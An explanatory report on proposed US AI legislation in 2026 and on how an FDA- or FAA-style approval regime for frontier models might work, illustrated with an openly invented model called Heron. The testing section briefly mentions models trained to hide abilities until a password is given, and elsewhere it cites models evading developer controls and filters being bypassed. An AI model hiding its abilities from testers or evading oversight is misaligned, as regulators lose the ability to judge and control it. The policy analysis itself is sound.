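In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a government power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. This looks like a halt power, since the government would have to decide to block a model. Companies would get a single national rule in exchange for more exposure to lawsuits.

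Unlike an approval requirement, the most restrictive bill would ban some releases even if the developer could show that its model was safe. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed on 23 September to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would also apply to existing systems. It covers models with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence, so its practical effect depends heavily on how regulators interpret those traits.

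The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is much milder. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. The results could show officials when a stronger law was needed, but the bill would not let them stop AI development or block a release. Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

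### Support and opposition

On 16 September a broad coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The coalition included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. They wanted more examination of models before both internal and public deployment, but did not ask for a licence.

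The SAFE AI Act comes closest to these requests. The revised FRONTIER Act now meets the request on state law but still lacks binding standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than the letter by requiring approval, so a group could sign the letter and oppose the bill without contradicting itself.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act attracted supporters who prefer private verification to detailed federal rules. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, said that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work where fixed rules would not, according to Capitol Releases. The Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward". Both endorsed the bill before Trahan restored the states' powers, so they may not support the current version.

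Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they assessed could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

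An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Hashim (2026) replied in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

Part of that criticism applies to both proposals. The July FRONTIER Act uses almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and it too would allow federal action against imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. The proposals differ more clearly on supervision. Trahan and Obernolte's verifiers would need a revocable licence, while Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons.

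After the June shutdown, Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to block models. But the public also has an interest in preventing officials from using that power to punish a company they dislike. A high threshold protects against such abuse but lets some serious risks through. A lower threshold with quick court review might strike a better balance.

### Prospects in the next Congress

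Federal AI bills made little progress in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In early October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said a deal was still a long way off on a reported bill by Republican leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, apparently the draft with the duty of care. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a weaker law after the November elections.

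The Democrats won those elections and will take control of Congress in January. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, which will then go to committees chaired by Democrats. This should help the three main proposals, all of which have Democratic sponsors.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a presidential veto. In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", though he signed the accord with the companies later that month. All three proposals also conflict with the White House's March recommendations, because they would create a new regulator and leave strict state laws in place.

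Whether federal law should override state law is likely to be the main bargaining point. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law and had three Republican sponsors. The revised version protects state law, and Obernolte has not formally joined, although Trahan says they are still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act now has a Republican backer, Maloy, who emphasised that it "leaves room for Utah". Her support suggests that a bill can protect state law and still win Republican votes, but one member is weak evidence about the party. Democrats may have to choose between a stronger federal law that overrides state law and a weaker one that does not.

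A halt power has better prospects than an approval requirement. The kill switch bill has sponsors from both parties, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The Senate draft, Anthropic's draft and the other two main proposals all include some power to block. By contrast, the MONITOR Act has no Republican backer, and its approval requirement would apply to every covered release, not just to a few emergencies. A serious attack involving an AI model could quickly change these prospects.

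Hashim and colleagues thought in November that federal legislation had grim prospects if AI was only a few months from being able to improve itself, though they gave the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act some chance. Their newsletter favours stronger regulation, so their doubts about quick passage are stronger evidence than their optimism about the two bills.

They thought the states might act sooner. On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on it from January. If California passed such a law before Congress acted, developers that had opposed federal rules might start asking Congress for one national standard, and the dispute over state law would become harder to settle.

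## How an approval requirement would work, step by step

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines Americans can buy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which aircraft designs can carry passengers. People who propose approval for AI models usually borrow from one or both. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this kind of regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company has to run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

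The United States began with a weaker system for medicines, a halt power under a 1906 law that let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale and giving the FDA 60 days to refuse, as *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that a drug works.

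Salvador also sets out a full approval process for AI, based mainly on the FAA's. The example below draws on that process and follows Heron, the model from earlier sections, from the end of training to a year after launch. Heron's developer, Alder, wants to sell online access to the model and publish its weights. Everything that happens to Heron is invented, but the facts about drugs and aircraft are real.

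### January: deciding whether Heron is covered

An approval agency needs a quick way to set aside the many models that pose little risk. Salvador would use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which the agency can check without testing the model. But Salvador lists the threshold's declining usefulness among the problems that could defeat an approval system unless much more research is done. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold does not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that regulators be able to change any threshold, because a measure that works today may work less well in a year.

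A screening test would be more accurate than a threshold based on computing power alone. The law could require every large developer to run the same short test of dangerous abilities and to apply for approval if a model scores above a set mark. This costs more, and it gives developers a reason to train models that score just below the mark. The law should probably use both, requiring the test only from developers who use more than a set amount of computing power, and an application only if the model scores above the mark.

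*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of particular models. An agency could then inspect Alder's general practices without ruling on Heron. This would work better when new versions are frequent, but a company with good practices could still release a dangerous model.

The agency must also define what it is approving. Medicine regulators usually approve a molecule, and aircraft regulators approve a design. Heron's behaviour depends on its weights, filters, standing instructions and the software tools customers connect to it. In this example, the agency approves the weights and safeguards together, for one form of release. Heron scores above the mark, so Alder needs one approval to sell online access and another to publish the weights.

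### 1 February: the application

The FAA gets involved long before an aircraft is finished. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the process in seven phases. Before any flight tests, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on which rules the design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. Some rules are very exact, such as the requirement that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual features, and it set 32 such conditions for the Airbus A380. The FDA also takes part early, with up to 30 days to review a company's plan before each phase of human trials.

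Salvador would have AI developers apply for permission before training. They would predict the model's abilities at set points, and the agency could pause training if the results far exceeded the predictions. Officials and developers would plan the safety tests during the months of training, which would save time later. But requiring permission to train would give the government power over research as well as release. The law in Heron's case covers only release, but Alder still consults the agency the previous autumn to find out which tests Heron will face.

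Alder's application contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes growing interest in safety cases. Alder's main claim is that ordinary customers cannot use Heron to attack a hospital much more effectively than they could with models already available. Alder breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches test results to each.

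Choosing the right claims is harder than supporting them. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know what can go wrong and can estimate, for example, how often a drug damages the liver. AI regulators have no comparable record, and they may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. A long and exact list of requirements could therefore leave out the most important danger. Salvador considers this perhaps the most threatening problem for AI approval.

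Alder also pays a fee. For fiscal year 2027, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for a drug application with clinical data, plus $416,857 a year for each eligible product, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The agency pools these fees, so a company is not paying for a particular decision. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the fees covered about three-quarters of the cost of drug review in fiscal year 2025.

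A fee of that size would be less than 5 percent of what the most capable models cost to train in 2024. The required tests are usually a much greater burden than the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups might give up on a product if they cannot manage even a basic audit.

### February: access and testing

The agency has to decide how much of the testing to do itself. Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA examines the results. Aircraft manufacturers run many of their own tests, but FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. The FAA lets approved outsiders, including manufacturers' employees, do certification work on its behalf. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2004 that these delegates performed about 90 percent of certification activities. This let FAA staff concentrate on new and complex designs, but GAO also found that the FAA supervised the delegates inconsistently.

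The Boeing 737 MAX showed the risks of relying on a manufacturer. The FAA spent about five years certifying it, but Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, and two of the aircraft crashed. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud charge. According to Ryan's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*, in 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue certificates for finished MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In 2025 it returned part of that authority, with FAA inspectors and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI agency that delegated tests to developers or private verifiers would also need to be able to take those tests back.

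Salvador wants the agency to have full access to the model, including its weights. Officials would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, without revealing which ones, and add private tests of their own. Keeping a copy of the weights on government computers would give thieves another target, so Heron's testers work on a secure system inside Alder's data centre.

They also need to know that Alder will release the same model they are testing. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities until a user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in 11 million cars that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. The agency therefore records a digital fingerprint of Heron's weights so that inspectors can compare it with the model on sale.

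These steps require skilled staff. The FAA has more than 1,300 people in aircraft certification, and the FDA's drug review programme paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025. An AI agency would have far fewer products to review, but it would compete with AI companies for the same specialists. Money alone may not be enough to recruit them. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four new reviewer posts, although fees were available to pay for them.

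Heron's testers confirm that the model can break into a simulated hospital network when its filters are off. With the filters on, they get some help from it in 6 of 500 attempts. In each of those 6, a model already on sale gives the same help.

### 3 March: decision, conditions and appeal

The FAA checks whether a design meets the agreed rules, while the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. Decisions under fixed rules are easier for developers to predict and for courts to review. Weighing benefits would let an AI agency approve a very useful model that narrowly fails one test, but it would also give officials more room for favouritism. Heron's agency applies fixed rules and approves online access after 30 days.

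The approval comes with conditions. Salvador proposes a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted ways to release a model and makes all others illegal. Under Heron's card, ordinary customers can use the filtered version, and vetted hospital security teams can use one with fewer limits. Alder must report serious incidents within three days and be able to cut off access within an hour.

The agency opposes publishing the weights because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters. The law puts the burden of proof on the agency, so it asks a judge to block publication. The judge blocks it for one year because no downloadable model can yet do what Heron does. Alder could have challenged the conditions on online access in the same court.

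### After launch: updates, monitoring and withdrawal

AI developers constantly change their models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. The FAA typically takes three to five years to certify a changed version of an existing aircraft, compared with five to nine for a new type, but even the shorter process is far too slow for AI. A regulator can also miss serious dangers in a modified product, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX as a changed version of an older 737.

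For medical devices, the FDA can approve a range of future changes in advance, and the company can then make them without another full review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this the most transferable innovation among the systems it compares. It says AI developers attempt something similar in their own safety policies, but without the outside check.

Heron's plan lets Alder add languages and tighten filters if it reruns a set of tests each time. In June, further training raises Heron's hacking score by a third. The plan doesn't cover that change, so Alder must apply again before releasing the new version, though it can keep selling the old one.

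In July, a start-up adapts Heron for hospital billing. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such changes can alter a model's risks, and that companies that build on the model may lack the expertise or information to test for them. The agency lets Alder's approval cover adapted versions that run on Alder's servers with its filters in place. Alder is then responsible for checking its customers' changes, which is reasonable because it can see and stop them.

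Under Salvador's scheme, oversight continues after launch through inspections, incident reports and new tests as better tools appear. Drug regulation shows that such follow-up can be weak. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI agency could make an approval expire if the developer missed a deadline for follow-up tests.

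In October, criminals get past Heron's filters and use Heron to attack two clinics. Alder reports the attack the next day, and the agency suspends Heron's programming tools. Alder adds a new filter, the agency tests it, and the tools return after nine days. The FAA did something similar in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors could check them.

By the following March, a foreign developer has published a model as capable as Heron. The agency does not ask the judge to renew the ban on publishing Heron's weights, because people who attack hospitals can already download an equivalent model.

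### Where AI differs from drugs and aircraft

An agency could forbid American cloud companies from offering the foreign model in this example, which never went through review, but it could not stop people from downloading it. Unapproved medicines, by contrast, are harder to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products from licensed providers. An approval system for AI would mainly control domestic developers, so its protection would depend on how far ahead they were of foreign open-weight models.

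AI's harms also depend more on who is using it. A drug trial can estimate how often typical patients will suffer a side effect, and nobody is trying to make the side effect worse. But a criminal using Heron keeps looking for the rare request that gets past the filters, so a low average failure rate is much less reassuring for a model than for a drug.

No profession controls access to a model's hacking skills the way doctors control access to risky medicines. Limiting Heron's full abilities to vetted security teams is a partial substitute for that control.

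### An invented example of testing errors

Suppose 100 models apply for approval and 5 are dangerous. The tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. The agency refuses every model the tests flag.

It refuses 4 of the 5 dangerous models and approves the other. It also refuses 10 percent of the 95 safe models, or 9.5 on average. Because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones, most of the 13 or 14 refusals are mistakes, even though the tests give the right answer for about 90 percent of models.

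The table shows how the averages change with different assumptions. The retest in the last row is as accurate as the original tests, and its errors are independent of theirs.

| Case | Dangerous models approved | Dangerous models refused | Safe models refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Better tests: catch 95%, wrongly flag 2% | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.9 | 71% |
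| Stricter pass mark: catch 95%, wrongly flag 30% | 0.25 | 4.75 | 28.5 | 14% |
| Rarer danger: 1 dangerous model in 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |
| Flagged models get a retest, and a pass clears them | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous release would be. In the original example, the agency blocks 4 dangerous releases and 9.5 safe ones. Leaving delay aside, that is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a safe release does good (9.5 ÷ 4). If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 12 times (9.9 ÷ 0.8). An attack that killed thousands of people would easily exceed either threshold, but a modest increase in online fraud might not.

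The retest lets through between 8 and 9 more safe models, but also 0.8 more dangerous ones. It is worthwhile only if the harm from releasing a dangerous model is less than about 11 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Each refusal in the example is final, but in practice many developers could fix their models and apply again, which would make mistaken refusals less harmful.

Review also delays every model, including the safe ones. Suppose Alder finishes a new model every two months and each review takes 30 days. Alder then has a model under review about half the time. If all its rivals have to wait too, customers get each model a month late, but new models still arrive every two months, as long as developers can keep working during reviews.

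Alder loses more if a rival doesn't have to wait. If an unregulated company matches each Alder model two months after Alder finishes it, the review takes up half of the two months in which Alder could have sold the best model on the market. With a 90-day review, Alder would finish its next model a month before it could sell the previous one.

### Approval compared with a halt power and liability

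Under a halt power, all 100 models in the example would go on sale without delay, including the 5 dangerous ones. The agency could then learn from real use, which is often better evidence than a test. It would probably stop fewer safe models by mistake, but some harm would occur before it acted.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses a similar choice. In its model, a regulator learns more about an activity's harms and benefits only after the activity begins, when undoing it is costly. Withdrawing a hosted AI model is costly because businesses may rely on it, and published weights cannot be recalled at all. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases.

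Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and there is no official to lobby. But a hospital that sued over an attack would have to show that the attack depended on Heron and that Alder was at fault, even though a criminal had chosen the target. Alder might also be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Liability therefore works better for frequent, limited harms than for catastrophes.

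*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares approval, withdrawal and liability in an economic model. It concludes that liability should discourage excessive experimentation when an activity benefits others only a little. When those benefits are large, the law should shield companies so that liability does not deter them. It also finds that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. Frontier models may bring both large benefits and catastrophic harms, so these results do not settle the question for AI. But they are a reason not to demand near-certainty of safety before approving a hosted model that the agency can later stop.

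The three tools can be combined, as approval and liability already are for medicines. A reasonable combination would require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Hosted models would need advance notice and testing, and officials would have the power to halt them. Developers would be liable in both cases. But a hosted model could do catastrophic harm before officials noticed. This is a large gap, and a legislator who thought such harm likely would have good reason to require approval for the most capable hosted models too.

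### Arguments for approval

Supporters mainly argue that some harms are irreversible, since a halt order cannot undo deaths from an earlier attack. Critics can reply that delay also causes irreversible harm, for example if a hospital is attacked while waiting for a model that would have found the flaw the attackers used. Giving defenders early access reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because many small hospitals will not be included.

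Approval also changes developers' incentives to test. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without the evidence the regulator requires. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make more profit from their newest products, so they want to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. Salvador expects AI developers to want this too, since their best models are soon surpassed.

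This incentive has limits. Developers may focus on passing the agency's tests instead of looking for dangers the tests miss. The Boeing case also shows that wanting future approvals does not always keep a company honest, although Salvador notes that aircraft makers need new approvals less often than drug companies do.

Another argument is that a common rule protects careful companies. If Alder spends an extra month on safety and its rivals do not, it may lose customers to them. A requirement that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. The argument is persuasive for American developers and for foreign ones that want to sell in the United States, but weaker for developers that publish weights abroad.

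### Arguments against approval

Opponents often first cite the cost of delay. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn good profits before competitors catch up. Each week of review shortens that period. Ball adds that investors are paying for huge data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world rather than to 100 approved customers.

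A firm deadline would limit the damage, and officials could test a model while the developer was finishing its own checks. But Congress would have to resist extending the deadline. Congress tripled the FDA's review period in 1962, and a serious AI accident could create similar pressure.

Gary Marcus warned of regulatory capture in 2023. An AI agency would be vulnerable because it would depend on the industry for much of its information and many of its recruits, though large developers can shape a voluntary system too. Publishing the standards and letting outside experts challenge them would help reduce the risk.

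The power to approve models could also become a tool of political control, as Loesel argues from China's experience. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which requires no new law. But the events of June 2026 showed that officials can put heavy pressure on developers without an approval law.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but finds the current informal system worse in some ways, because a process set by Congress would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal. The concession is notable because Londoño is an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval. The argument supports clear legal limits on the government's power more than it supports approval itself, since a halt power could include the same protections.

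Opponents also fear that an approval requirement would help China. Closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. This is a real drawback, but the review would mostly delay customers' access, since developers could use the model internally and continue their research while they wait.

Strict rules do not always drive an industry abroad. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated medicines more lightly than the United States but later moved towards the American standard. Medicines are a limited guide, though, because a company must meet each country's rules to sell there, while anyone can download a model from abroad. The argument about China is strongest for open weights, because if an American agency often refused to let developers publish them, companies around the world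 that wanted to run their own models would have more reason to choose Chinese ones.
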